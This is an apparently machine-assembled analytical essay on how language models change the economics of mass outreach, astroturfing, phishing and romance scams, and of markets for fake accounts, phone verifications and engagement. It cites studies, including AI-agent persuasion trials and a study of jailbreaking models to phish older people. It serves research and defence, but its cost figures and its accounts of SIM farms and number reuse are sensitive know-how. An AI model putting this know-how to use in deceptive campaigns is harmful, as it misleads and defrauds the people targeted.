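# Mass automated outreach and astroturfing with language models, and the cost of trusting online communication

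## What these practices are and what online trust used to rest on

Mass automated outreach means using software to send large numbers of individually worded messages. It need not deceive anyone. A charity does it when its software writes a different thank-you note to each of 20,000 donors. Astroturfing means making an organised campaign look like the spontaneous opinion of many independent people. A property developer does it when its staff write to the local paper as "concerned neighbours" to support the developer's car park. The word plays on AstroTurf, a brand of artificial grass, and goes back to 1985, when the Texas senator Lloyd Bentsen applied it to a pile of cards and letters promoting the insurance industry's interests.

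Astroturfing campaigns often use synthetic personas, which are invented people with names, histories and styles, whose accounts are run partly or wholly by software. One might be "Carol", a retired nurse who comments on the local news every morning. Campaigns also buy fake engagement, meaning likes, follows, views, ratings or reviews that do not come from real interest or experience. *Serf and Turf* (2011), a study of paid online crowds, gives the example of a new restaurant that pays an intermediary, who then pays a crowd of workers to post favourable reviews. Each worker sends back a link or a screenshot as proof. An effort to shape opinion or politics is called an influence operation when the people behind it hide themselves.

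Astroturfing campaigns invent many speakers because people are more likely to believe a message that seems to come from several independent sources, as *Detecting and Tracking the Spread of Astroturf Memes in Microblog Streams* (2010) noted in an early attempt to find such campaigns on Twitter. This tendency is sensible, since the pooled judgement of a crowd can beat that of a single expert. But *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) points out that this holds only while the members of the crowd judge independently. A thousand accounts run by one operator provide only as much information as one opinion. The false appearance of wide agreement they create is called synthetic consensus.

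### Who wrote it, who sent it, how many agree

Someone who reads a message from a stranger may want to know whether a person wrote it, whether the sender is who they claim to be, and whether the view it expresses is as widely held as it seems. People who talk about "bots" and "fakes" tend to treat these as one question, but the answer can be no to one and yes to the others.

People now use AI in some way for about half of the emails they send to the office of one British Labour MP, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Generated Correspondence Adds to UK Public Bodies' Workload* (2026), which relays a report in The Guardian. A tenant who has a chatbot turn a complaint about damp into a formal letter has not really written it. But the tenant and the damp are real, and a reader who takes the letter as one person's grievance is correct.

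In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission took public comments on repealing its net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic alike. Broadband for America, a coalition of providers and trade groups, paid $4.2 million for a campaign that generated 8.5 million fake comments, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021), which reported on an inquiry by the New York Attorney General. The coalition had hired marketing firms to sign up real people by offering gift cards. Almost all of the firms instead made up responses and put real people's names on them, according to Law Street Media's *New York AG Investigation Report Finding 18 Million Fake Comments*. Fortune (2021) reported that they copied names and addresses they already held, and that one firm used stolen data. The Attorney General found no evidence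 that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud. Language models played no part in the campaign, since none could write a usable letter in 2017.

The other side of that debate also had fake comments. More than 9.3 million comments in favour of net neutrality came from fictional identities, and a 19-year-old college student submitted most of them using automated software. The student did not need to use real people's names, but an official who gauged opinion by counting comments would have been misled just as badly. The fakes on either side do not show which side had more real supporters, because a view can be both popular and astroturfed.

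The question about numbers is also the hardest to answer. *Trend Alert* (Jakesch, 2021) describes campaigns in an Indian general election in which a political organisation in the background asked volunteers to post for its cause. The volunteers were real people who supported the cause, but onlookers were misled into thinking that all of them had spoken up unprompted. Jakesch leaves open whether this is authentic political participation, and it is hard to see how anyone could settle that in general, since every party asks its members to promote it publicly.

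Astroturfing obscures the "who" and the "why" of a message, in the terms of *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023), and it can do so without any false text. In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) imagine an army of AI-run accounts that write nothing and only repost what real people have said, picking whatever serves the operator. The reposted text is all written by people and may well be sincere. A perfect detector of machine-written text would therefore miss this operation, even though it would flag the tenant's machine-written letter about damp.

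### What deception used to cost

People have long used false identities online. Adler and colleagues argue that the need for human labour limited the scale and quality of this deception. An operator had to write a plausible message, obtain an identity to send it from, and answer the people who replied. Readers who took a personal-looking message at face value were relying on the work this required, mostly without knowing it.

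Bulk email avoided nearly all of this work. One text went to millions of addresses, and plain advertising spam needed no conversation afterwards. Fraud did need one. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, looked at the scam in which a stranger offers a share of some West African fortune. Sending the email costs next to nothing, but each person who answers it requires a large amount of interaction, and most of them will never pay. Let *d* be the share of people who would eventually pay, *G* the net gain from one of them, and *C* the cost of working on somebody who turns out not to pay. Pursuing everyone makes money only if

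*d* > *C* / (*G* + *C*).

If one person in a hundred is a viable victim, *G* has to be more than 99 times *C*. Ordinary spam is profitable at almost any *d* because *C* is close to zero. When *C* is weeks of correspondence, the scammer has to be choosy. Herley's answer to the question in the title is that a far-fetched story puts off all but the most gullible, so the people who do reply are worth the scammer's time. The work of corresponding with victims thus protected everybody a little more sceptical than that. The protection was strong, since in Herley's model a tenfold fall in the density of victims can mean a thousandfold fall in the number that the scammer finds. The same model implies that if *C* drops, people whom scammers used to leave alone become worth pursuing.

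Messages that looked personal needed staff to write them. The best-known employer was the Internet Research Agency in St. Petersburg, the original "troll factory". According to the U.S. Department of Justice's indictment in *United States of America v. Internet Research Agency LLC*, it had hundreds of employees, and by July 2016 more than eighty of them targeted the American public. They posed as Americans, worked day and night shifts to match US time zones, and had lists of US holidays. By September 2016 the monthly budget exceeded $1.25 million, though this also paid for work aimed at Russians and at other countries.

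Sergei K., a former employee, described the daily routine in *Inside The 'Propaganda Kitchen'*, an interview with the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL. Management expected about 120 comments in an 11-hour shift. Most staff earned around 40,000 rubles a month, then $524, which comes to between 20 and 30 cents per comment, assuming fifteen to twenty shifts a month. The staff kept a huge stack of SIM cards because websites verified new accounts by texting a code to a phone number. They made up names and took photographs from other people's profiles, sometimes those of dead people. Sergei K. probably handled more than 100 fake accounts, and he had to choose one that suited each comment, because a teenage girl commenting on a nuclear arms treaty, for example, would have looked odd.

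The trolls also replied to one another, so a thread looked like an exchange between strangers. Another former worker, Marat Burkhard, explained the method in Business Insider's *Russian internet trolls are trained to spread propaganda in three-person teams*. Three paid employees staged each argument. One played the "villain" who criticised the authorities, a second answered with a picture, and a third posted a link in support.

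Paying salaries did not ensure careful work, either. Schoch, Keller and colleagues (2022), in *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world*, explain why. The organiser wants original, convincing contributions but cannot easily check how much effort went into a persona, while the hired commenter wants to get through the shift. So commenters took shortcuts, posted during office hours and went quiet on days off. Schoch and colleagues examined the campaigns that Twitter had disclosed up to February 2021, together with one by the South Korean secret service. On average, 74% of the accounts in a campaign posted or reposted the same message as another campaign account within a short time. Such behaviour was negligible among ordinary users. Before language models, then, an operator could either send similar messages in bulk or hire staff to write personal ones, and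 the staff tended to produce similar messages too.

In 2016, one percent of Twitter users saw 70% of what the Internet Research Agency posted there, and researchers found no measurable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute this to the limits of human labour, blunt messaging and slow iteration. They may be right, but they also note that field experiments on online manipulation find modest shifts in attitude, if any. If opinions are hard to move, cheaper labour would produce many more messages but not much more influence.

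### What language models and AI agents add

A language model is an AI system trained on text to write and reply in ordinary language. It can word every message differently, in whatever style or language the operator wants, so a mass campaign no longer has to contain the repeated wording that exposed older ones. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools so that it can carry out a series of actions with little human input. For example, it can draft a comment, post it, read the replies and respond, at any hour of the day. Schroeder and colleagues compare the old networks of automated accounts to megaphones repeating one script, and the coming ones to conversationalists with thousands of distinct personas.

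These tools probably help operators least with identity. A language model can supply a life story and a consistent voice, and an image generator can supply a face. Adler and colleagues reported that by 2024, AI systems could also solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep programs out. But passports and phone numbers that can receive codes are not text, so operators still have to get them elsewhere.

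Most of the labour went into answering replies, and the best evidence on this work comes from organised crime. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 145 insiders from the compounds in Southeast Asia that run romance-baiting scams, in which a new online friend gains the victim's trust over weeks and then steers the victim into a fake investment. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff did nothing but make first contact and chat. Many such workers are victims of trafficking. All 34 insiders who were asked about AI reported daily use of ChatGPT, chiefly to polish, translate and draft messages that workers then pasted into the chat. None described a scam that ran without people. They said the main obstacle to full automation was price, because trafficked labour still cost less than paying for a model by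 the message. That comparison dates from 2025 at the latest, and falling model prices make it less likely to hold.

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether a machine could do the chatting. For a week, 22 volunteers texted with two partners, one a person and one an AI agent, without knowing that either was a machine. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The agent persuaded 46% of them and the human partners 18%, or roughly ten people against four. The exact gap deserves little weight because the sample is tiny, the human partners had six hours of training while real scammers have months of practice, and the two partners recommended different apps. The more important result is that the agent could keep up a friendship for a week, using models that newer ones have since surpassed.

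Writing to an MP used to take time, effort and some knowledge of how government works, as Davey (2026) observes in *The Slop Gap*, and people who were short of all three can now send a competent letter. But the recipients may have much more work to do. A Russian digest of the British reporting, Kommersant's *The Guardian* (2026), describes users who produce a complaint in seconds and staff who spend enormous amounts of time studying it and preparing an answer. Bulk email created a similar imbalance. Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide, so others lost roughly $100 for every dollar of revenue. That kind of spam was easy to recognise and invited no conversation, but language models write messages that are harder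 to recognise, and they can also reply. As writing, posing as someone and replying become easier, the burden could fall on the sender, the platform, the person who has to read all the messages, or honest writers whom people no longer believe.

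## What a personalised message costs, and when sending it pays

A charity and a fraudster who write to strangers face the same sum. Let *c* be the cost of one message, *v* the value of one success (a donation, a sale, a stolen password) and *r* the share of messages that succeed. Sending pays when *r* × *v* exceeds *c*, so the break-even response rate is

*r* = *c* / *v*.

Herley's condition for pursuing everyone is the same rule, because the net gain *G* and the cost *C* add up to *v*.

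Some invented figures show how the success rate needed to break even depends on *c*. A message costs $2.50 if a person paid $15 an hour spends ten minutes writing it. If a success is worth $50, one message in twenty has to succeed. If a language model writes the message for a cent, one in 5,000 is enough. But the sender also needs an account. If an account costs $0.26 and sends 20 messages before the platform removes it, that adds 1.3 cents to the cost of each message.

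| Illustrative case | Cost per message | Break-even response rate | Messages per success at break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes of a person's time | $2.50 | 5% | 20 |
| Machine-written text | $0.01 | 0.02% | 5,000 |
| Machine-written text and an account | $0.023 | about 0.046% | about 2,170 |

The account now costs the sender more per message than the text does. If the text were free, the break-even rate would fall only to 0.026%, but if the platform removed the account after five messages instead of 20, the rate would rise to 0.124%. A charge on each message would also raise it.

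The formula leaves out the time lost by people who read the message and do not respond. At a 5% response rate, the sender messages 20 people for each success. At 0.046%, the sender messages about 2,170. If each of them spends five seconds deciding to ignore the message, together they lose about three hours for every $50 the sender takes in.

### What bulk spam earned

The classic measurement of how few people respond to spam, *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008), long predates language models. The researchers infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam, and changed the links in some of its emails to lead to a copy of the online pharmacy that the spam advertised. The copy showed an error page when a visitor tried to check out, so the researchers could count attempted purchases without taking any money.

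The campaign sent almost 350 million pharmacy emails with the altered links in 26 days. Mail servers accepted about a quarter of them, 10,522 visitors reached the site, and 28 tried to buy something. Their purchases would have come to $2,731.88, or nearly $100 each. Spammers for hire charged a little under $80 per million emails at the time, which is less than a hundredth of a cent per email, but the campaign would still have cost over $25,000, far more than its sales would have brought in. To break even, it needed a sale for about every 1.2 million emails, and it got one for every 12 million.

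Kanich and colleagues suspect that Storm's operators ran the pharmacy campaign themselves and so paid nobody for delivery. If so, the business could have been profitable, since they put the whole network's pharmacy revenue at roughly $3.5 million a year. They warn other researchers not to reuse their response rates elsewhere, which is sensible given that the estimate rests on 28 people. Their finding about spam filters is more durable. Fewer than one pharmacy email in 10,000 reached the inbox in their test accounts at Gmail and Yahoo. The response rate therefore depends on delivery as well as persuasion, and individually worded messages may do better at both.

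### What the words cost

*A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) estimates how much language models could save operators on writing. Its figures for human labour come from press reports on Russian operations, where writers earned $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and produced five to 25 posts an hour. Drawing at random from these ranges gives an average of 44 cents per post. A language model's output cost 0.06 to 2.4 cents per post at 2023 prices.

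Musser doubted that most operators would let a model of that time post unsupervised, so the main scenario has a person who reviews the drafts. Let *w* be the hourly wage, *L* the number of posts a person can write in an hour, *a* the number of times faster that reviewing is than writing, *p* the share of drafts that are usable, and *m* the model's cost per draft. The model saves money when

(*w* / (*aL*) + *m*) / *p* < *w* / *L*.

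Since the model's cost per draft, *m*, is tiny next to wages, using the model saves money when *a* > 1/*p*, where *a* is how many times faster it is to review a draft than to write a post, and *p* is the share of drafts that are usable. If only one draft in four is usable, reviewing has to be more than four times as fast as writing. Musser let *a* range from two to ten and found that a model starts to save money, on average, once about 25% of its drafts are usable. At 75%, the operator saves more than $3 million on ten million posts, or about two thirds of the cost of having people write them. Several governments were already operating on that scale. By the end of 2021, for example, accounts linked to Serbia and to Saudi Arabia had each posted about 17 million tweets.

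Monitoring by AI companies would offset little of this saving. Musser calculated that if an operator could switch to a freely downloadable model 90% as reliable as the monitored one, even ideal monitoring would add less than $250,000 to the cost of those ten million posts.

Three million dollars is less than three months of the Internet Research Agency's 2016 budget, so the saving is useful to a state but hardly decisive. Musser also notes that maintaining many accounts often costs more than writing the content, as it does in the invented example above. The calculation also covers only one side of the break-even formula. A political post produces no sale, so nobody can work out what response it needs to break even without knowing whether such posts change minds.

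Reviewing was the main expense left in Musser's model, and it has become less necessary. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues judged that 71% of their AI-written emails needed no changes, compared with 25% of a set from the year before.

### How often personalised emails get a click

Phishing uses deceptive messages to get people to click a harmful link or give up a password, and spear phishing is phishing aimed at a particular person. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) compared emails written by the language model GPT-4, emails people designed using a set of rules for credible and relevant messages, and emails made by combining the two methods. According to Heiding and colleagues, models at that time still needed human help to match experts.

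Their own trial a year later found no such gap. They recruited 101 people through flyers and mailing lists at universities and split them at random into four groups. One group received an ordinary spam email, slightly adapted to get past filters, and 12% clicked the link. An email written by human experts drew clicks from 54%. A program that searched the web for each person, wrote a profile and composed an email also drew clicks from 54% without human help, and from 56% when a person checked its work. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), reports the same rates.

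These numbers are widely cited, but they need to be read with caution. Each group had about 25 people, so one person changes the rate by four percentage points. The participants had given their field of study and agreed to receive marketing emails based on it, so they were roughly expecting an email about a research project in their field. People who hadn't signed up for anything would probably be warier. Another bias lowers the rates, because only 60 of the 101 participants showed any activity after signing up, and some of the rest may never have opened the email.

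The trial is also weaker evidence for personalisation than it looks, because an untailored email did as well as the emails that the program composed for each person. The experts wrote one email inviting students of any background to join interdisciplinary research projects, and sent it to their whole group. A good general email was enough for an audience of students and researchers, although Heiding and colleagues reasonably expect such an email to do worse with a more varied audience.

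The difference in cost is much clearer. When the researchers did the program's work by hand for four targets, they took about 34 minutes per target, while the program used about four cents of computing per email. In their economic model, a successful attack is worth $136. They had no figure for how often clicks lead to fraud, so they used 2.35%, the median rate at which lawful marketing turns clicks into sales. A click is then worth about $3.20. Half an hour of labour at the average Russian wage costs $2.74, so a handmade email needs a click rate of about 86% to break even. The automated email costs five cents plus a minute of somebody's time, so it needs about 4%. If both have a click rate of 54%, only the automated email makes money.

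That result depends on counting half an hour of expert labour for every recipient, though in the trial the experts wrote one text for about 25 people. Divided among that group, their labour would have cost about 11 cents per recipient, and the handmade email would have been profitable too. The model also leaves out the time it takes to turn a click into money, and Heiding and colleagues acknowledge that this inflates all their profit estimates. Building the program adds an estimated $16,120, so at the median rate an attacker would have to write to about 10,200 people to break even. At the lowest marketing rate the figure is about 54,000, and at the highest about 2,900.

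Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) have since tested personalisation itself in a much larger experiment, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*. They used the email addresses of 7,700 people to search for personal information about them. The targets were employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university, according to Fame Systems' *AI Spear Phishing Tested* (2026), so they were more like ordinary office workers than students who answered a flyer would be. Phishing Tackle, a security training company, reports that personalised emails got nearly three times as many clicks as generic ones and cost about three US cents each.

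Even when few people click on a generic message, tripling that number can justify spending three cents to personalise it. If a click is worth $3.20, personalising pays when at least about one in 200 people would have clicked on the generic version. Phishing Tackle observes that attackers used to reserve tailored messages for people like finance directors and system administrators because of the cost. At three cents a message, cost is no longer a reason to exclude other staff, such as receptionists. BIFOLD (2026), one of the institutes behind the study, recommends making it harder to link public information to a person, which would raise the attacker's costs or spoil the tailoring.

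In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 volunteers from a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California. Twelve people clicked, which is 11% of the participants but only 4.5% of the 268 emails. The result does not show that older people are harder to fool than students, because the emails came from general templates and the volunteers may have grown suspicious. They knew they were in a study about emails and received one to three emails each within a few days. The trial also included no emails written by people, so it cannot show whether using AI made any difference.

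A click also does not necessarily lead to a loss. One of the twelve, a retired physician aged 85, told the researchers about a recent real scam that almost succeeded, but the bank declined the payment. When fraud does succeed, the loss can be far larger than $136. According to FBI figures that Heiding and Lermen cite, more than 147,000 Americans aged 60 and over reported losing nearly $4.9 billion to online fraud in 2024, or about $33,000 each. The figures cover all online fraud and do not show how much of it involved AI. If a success brings in $33,000, a fraudster can spend $330 on every target and break even by succeeding with 1% of them, so even fraud that takes weeks of conversation can pay for itself.

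### When software answers the replies

Herley's explanation of the Nigerian scam depends on the time those weeks of conversation take. In an online catalogue of such emails, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money and 34% named another West African country, although the senders could have claimed to be from anywhere. Herley argues that a more believable story would almost certainly bring in more replies, and more people who eventually pay, but would earn the scammer less.

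Suppose, for example, that a believable scam email draws 1,000 replies, five of them from people who will pay $2,000 each, while a far-fetched one draws 50 replies, three of them from people who will pay that amount. If each correspondence takes $20 worth of labour, the believable email brings in $10,000 and costs $20,000, while the far-fetched one brings in $6,000 and costs $1,000. The scammer does better with the far-fetched email because it keeps away 948 people who would have talked for a while and then backed out.

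If software writes the replies instead, at 50 cents per correspondence, the believable email makes $9,500 and the far-fetched one $5,975, so the scammer should switch to the believable one. The absurdity that used to warn most readers was there to save labour. Once software does that work, scammers would have no reason to keep it, and people who rely on it to spot scams could miss them.

Cheap replies also make scammers less likely to run out of money before finding a victim, a risk that kept some of them out of business. Herley considers a scammer with $10,000 who spends $20 on each attempt, in a population where one person in a thousand is a viable victim. This scammer has about a 60% chance of running out of money before finding a victim. At 50 cents an attempt, the same budget covers 20,000 attempts, and failing to find a victim becomes very unlikely. Each attempt also gives the scammer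 some information about who is worth pursuing, which was hard to get before because victims were so rare.

One of Herley's proposed defences also becomes weaker, because it works only as long as the scammer's time is valuable. Volunteers known as scam-baiters answer these emails to waste the sender's time. According to the model, adding plausible targets who will never pay can hurt a scammer far out of proportion to their number.

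The romance-baiting compounds are the closest thing to a test of this, but they still screen their targets. Their stories are quite believable, so they screen by asking questions instead. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that workers have to find out a target's age, job, family situation and investment experience in the first few conversations. The team then decides whether to continue, and drops people who have little money, rarely answer or keep expressing doubts. Software that chatted for almost nothing could keep talking to all of them. By late 2025 some compounds were trying out machine-written greetings, or letting one worker handle several chats at once with a model's help.

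The last stage would still need people. All 145 insiders said that senior specialists take over when it is time to extract the money, and Gressel and colleagues expect this to continue. If they are right, the specialists' time would limit how many people could be robbed, and scammers would filter their targets just before the handover instead of at the first message. More people would then spend weeks in a false friendship, including many whom the specialists never have time to rob.

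Most of the evidence on how well software handles the middle stage comes from the week-long trial in which an AI agent persuaded more volunteers to install an app than its human counterparts did. The volunteers also rated the agent higher for trust and sent it between 70% and 80% of their messages. A few became suspicious, but nearly all of those accepted its excuses. Once the researchers revealed that one partner was a machine, 20 of the 22 volunteers could tell which, so there had been signs that they could have noticed earlier.

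The trial provides little evidence about *r* in the break-even formula, because the volunteers had agreed to text each partner for at least 15 minutes a day. A real scammer loses most targets at once, because most strangers never answer a "wrong number" message. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled in the trial withdrew, for reasons unrelated to it. Installing a free app at a friend's suggestion is also a much smaller step than sending that friend one's savings.

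### Sales, fundraising and campaigning

Honest senders also weigh the cost of a message against its expected return. Direct mail campaigns had an average response rate of 2.15%, according to 2007 trade figures cited by Kanich and colleagues, and cost $250 to $1,000 per thousand letters, or about $12 to $47 per response. At that price, a charity had to choose whom to write to, and it left out people who had given $10 once and never again. At two cents a message, it can write to them too and mention the cause they gave to.

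At 34 minutes per email, a sales representative who researches each prospect by hand can send 14 emails in an eight-hour day. With software, the number depends mostly on how many addresses the company can find. A political campaign can likewise send a separate appeal to every voter on its list, including those it used to skip because they seemed unlikely to donate or volunteer.

*Impact of AI Personalization on Email Clicks and Conversions*, a thesis from Utrecht University, notes that many personalisation tools advertise large gains in efficiency and returns, but that evidence from real use remains limited. To gather more, the study used a simulated phishing campaign inside a professional services firm. Phishing can stand in for marketing here because both begin by getting someone to open an email and click. Heiding and colleagues argue that a good phishing email differs from a legitimate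 one only in the sender's intentions. If so, a model that refused to write phishing emails would often have to refuse legitimate ones too.

Honest senders have a reason for restraint that fraudsters lack. A charity signs its own name, and people who find its emails tiresome may unsubscribe or stop giving. If each message loses it five cents' worth of goodwill, the break-even rate in the earlier example triples, from 0.046% to about 0.15%. A fraudster who abandons the account after 20 messages loses no goodwill. But the charity counts only its own losses, even though every sender's emails make people less patient with the others'. Response rates may well fall as the volume grows, but a sender paying two cents a message can make up for that, at least for a while, by sending more.

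## Buying fake accounts, followers and reviews

A language model can write a thousand comments in minutes, but if they all appear under one name, readers will attribute them to one person. An operator who wants to look like a thousand people needs close to a thousand accounts. Likes, follows and star ratings depend on accounts even more, because they require no text and a platform usually counts only one per account.

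Platforms therefore try to make accounts hard to get in bulk. CAPTCHAs barely help, since *ThermoCAPTCHA* (2026) reports that paid workers solve them for $1 to $4 per thousand. Most platforms now text a code to a new user's phone, which is a bigger obstacle. Most people have only one or two numbers, so someone who wants a thousand accounts would seem to need a lot of SIM cards.

### Renting a phone number for one message

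But the operator only needs to read one message sent to the number, not own it. Sellers keep thousands of SIM cards in racks of equipment called SIM farms and charge a fee for each verification code. Anton Dek, who studies this market, says in the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* that sellers can use one card for hundreds of platforms. They recover the cost of the card by selling codes for popular services such as Facebook and Telegram, then profit from codes for smaller ones.

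Some platforms also let one phone number verify several accounts. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026) calculate the operator's savings in *Identity Amortization*. If a number costs *K* and supports *m* accounts, and each account has other costs of *c*, then each account costs *K*/*m* + *c* instead of *K* + *c*. For example, if a $1 number supports five accounts and each has five cents of other costs, the cost per account falls from $1.05 to 25 cents. Using published prices, Maleki and colleagues find that estimates based on one number per account overstate the operator's cost by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3.

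Platforms can limit how many accounts share a phone number, which prevents sellers from reusing one number for many fake accounts. This limit doesn't affect people who want only one account, whereas raising the price of phone numbers would burden everyone. Personhood credentials, which each issuer would limit to one per person, would be even more expensive for sellers to get around.

In October 2025, police in Latvia seized about 1,200 SIM boxes, which are devices that hold many cards at once, and 40,000 SIM cards from a network behind 49 million fake accounts, according to TechRadar's *Massive SIM farm network powering 49 million fake accounts taken apart*. That is more than 1,200 accounts per seized card, though the group had probably discarded many other cards by then. Customers rented the numbers through a website and used them to open accounts on social media and messaging services,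 The Record reported. Eurojust's *Decisive action against various online scams in Austria and Latvia* (2025) reports over 3,000 fraud victims.

*Your Code is 0000* (2023) found that people mostly used disposable phone numbers to get around verification. But some customers have innocent reasons. *The new threat from Russia and China is in your mobile phone* (2026), an article from The i Paper, describes Britons who use temporary numbers to stay anonymous when they shop or date online.

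In April 2025, the UK became the first country in Europe to pass a law against SIM farms, but Russian and Chinese companies were still offering UK numbers in September 2026. Russia banned the registration of accounts for third parties, and by September 2025 sellers had stopped offering Russian numbers, though those based in Russia still sold numbers from other countries.

### What a verified account costs in each country

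Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the online manipulation economy*, introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the daily price of SMS verifications for 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. According to the index's *Methodology*, the researchers found 17 sellers, ranked them by web traffic and chose a few of the larger ones that openly publish prices and stock. A script collects the data, and each average is weighted by the number of verifications available at each price. These are asking prices, so they do not show how many verifications people bought.

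The table below gives the averages for the year to July 2025 and uses them in the earlier invented example. In that example, a message costs one cent to write, an account sends 20 messages before the platform removes it, and a success is worth $50.

| Country | Average price of one SMS verification | Cost per message, including the text | Messages per success at break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | 25.7 cents | about 195 |
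| Australia | $3.24 | 17.2 cents | about 290 |
| United States | $0.26 | 2.3 cents | about 2,170 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | 1.5 cents | about 3,330 |
| Russia | $0.08 | 1.4 cents | about 3,570 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and photo ID requirements. To recover the price of the account, a sender who needs a Japanese account has to succeed about eleven times as often as one who can use an American account.

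The listed price can understate what a working account costs. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large seller and over 90% with another. If both charged 26 cents per attempt and gave no refunds, a working account would cost about $1.24 from the first and 29 cents from the second. Much of the difference comes from the type of SIM. Virtual numbers are cheap, but many platforms block them because they often carry data that identifies them as business numbers, while physical SIMs look like those of ordinary customers.

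Strict rules in one country also give its residents limited protection, because many platforms do not show where an account comes from. A Facebook account registered in Russia can comment on an American election without most readers noticing its origin. WhatsApp and Telegram accounts display a phone number, so an operator who wants to pass as a local needs a local number. This may help explain why verifications cost an average of $1.02 for WhatsApp and $0.89 for Telegram, compared with $0.10 for X and Instagram. X has started to label accounts with their country of origin, but many sellers offer ways around the labels.

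The same difference appears before elections. The researchers examined prices for eight platforms in the 30 days before 61 national elections and found that they rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp. They found no link between elections and prices on platforms like Facebook and Instagram. They think influence operations were buying local accounts, which would fit this pattern.

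However, a price can also rise because supply has shrunk, for example if a messaging service blocks more numbers before a vote. Sales figures would help to show which happened, since higher demand increases sales and lower supply reduces them, but the index records only prices and stock. Even if demand rose, the buyers could have been fraudsters taking advantage of the campaign. The index could also miss the largest operations, since states often use their own infrastructure, as Dek notes. The increase would hardly deter a buyer, because at Telegram's average price, 12% adds about $1,070 to the cost of 10,000 accounts.

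### What a few hundred euros of fake engagement buys

Many buyers pay for likes, followers or comments from accounts that a seller controls instead of buying the accounts. The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research organisation in Riga, has tested this market repeatedly since 2019 by buying fake engagement for its own posts and watching how the platforms respond. In the first test, the centre reported a sample of the fake accounts to the platforms, and more than 95% were still active three weeks later. The centre judged that over 90% of purchased engagement served commercial purposes.

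Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) report the latest test in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*. Between September and November 2025, they bought engagement for 126 non-political posts on seven platforms and received 17,553 comments, 37,814 likes, 16,025 shares and 27,653 views from 30,011 fake accounts. They give the cost as €252, or about a quarter of a cent per item. They give the same cost for a separate test with advertisements, so one of the figures may be a mistake. However, they report that the experiment's ten cryptocurrency payments came to about $230, which suggests that €252 is roughly right.

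| Platform | Price of a fake account, in euro cents | Fake accounts removed after five weeks | Fake engagement still online after four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 8.6 | 39% | 79% |
| Instagram | 0.8 | 22% | 84% |
| TikTok | 7.2 | 4% | 68% or 83% |
| X | 1.3 | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | 6.7 | 55% | 56% |
| VKontakte | 71.5 | 96% | 70% |
| Bluesky | 11.6 | 55% | 100% |

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues give two different figures for the engagement left on TikTok. On average, the platforms removed about half of the fake accounts, up from 13% in 2024. That is a real improvement, although the average counts each platform equally and would be 43% without VKontakte, a Russian network.

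Deleting a fake account does not necessarily remove its likes and comments. VKontakte deleted nearly all of the fake accounts but left most of their likes and comments in place, and Bluesky deleted more than half without any reduction in engagement. A customer who bought 1,000 likes loses nothing if the platform deletes the accounts behind them but the post's like count stays the same.

Cheap accounts also do not always mean that a platform is lax. Fake accounts on X cost little more than a cent, yet X was the most expensive place to buy a standard package of likes, comments, views and followers. X accounts may be cheap because they do not last, and sellers may charge more for engagement because they have to keep replacing the accounts.

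Comments used to cost much more than likes because somebody had to write them. In the centre's 2022 test, €10 bought 90,000 views, 10,000 likes or 200 comments. In the recent advertising test, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues paid €121 for 17,442 comments, about 1,440 per €10. Machine-written text may partly explain the lower price per comment, but the two tests differ, and the sellers delivered more than three times as many Instagram comments as the researchers had ordered.

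Buyers can also use fake accounts to run advertisements. In the advertising test, the researchers got 206,234 views for €130 by running advertisements from accounts they had bought. The platforms distributed these posts, so the researchers did not need other fake accounts to spread them. Accounts ready to run advertisements cost more than ordinary ones, and the difference was largest on YouTube.

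The sellers seem to be small businesses. One, apparently based in Russia, received about $265,000 over 26 months, or around $10,000 a month, through the payment address that investigators could identify. It probably used other addresses, but even several times that amount would be far below the Internet Research Agency's monthly budget of $1.25 million.

### Fake reviews

Sellers on Amazon have a reason to buy reviews because such platforms use ratings to rank search results, so a better rating can make a product more visible as well as more attractive (Proserpio, Hollenbeck and He, 2021, *How Fake Customer Reviews Do — and Don't — Work*). In *The Market for Fake Reviews*, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2022) found that sellers of a wide range of products bought reviews in large private groups on Facebook and other sites. This trade relied on people and was thriving before language models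 could write a decent review.

*Misinformation and Mistrust* (Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li, 2024) followed about 1,500 products whose sellers had bought reviews in such groups, along with their close competitors. It used the data to model the market with and without fake reviews. Sellers who bought reviews sold an average of 27.2% more units, according to UCLA Anderson Review. The median one also raised its price by $0.23, while the median honest seller cut its price by $0.06 to compete. Shoppers lost about $0.24 on balance, or 1% of the median purchase price.

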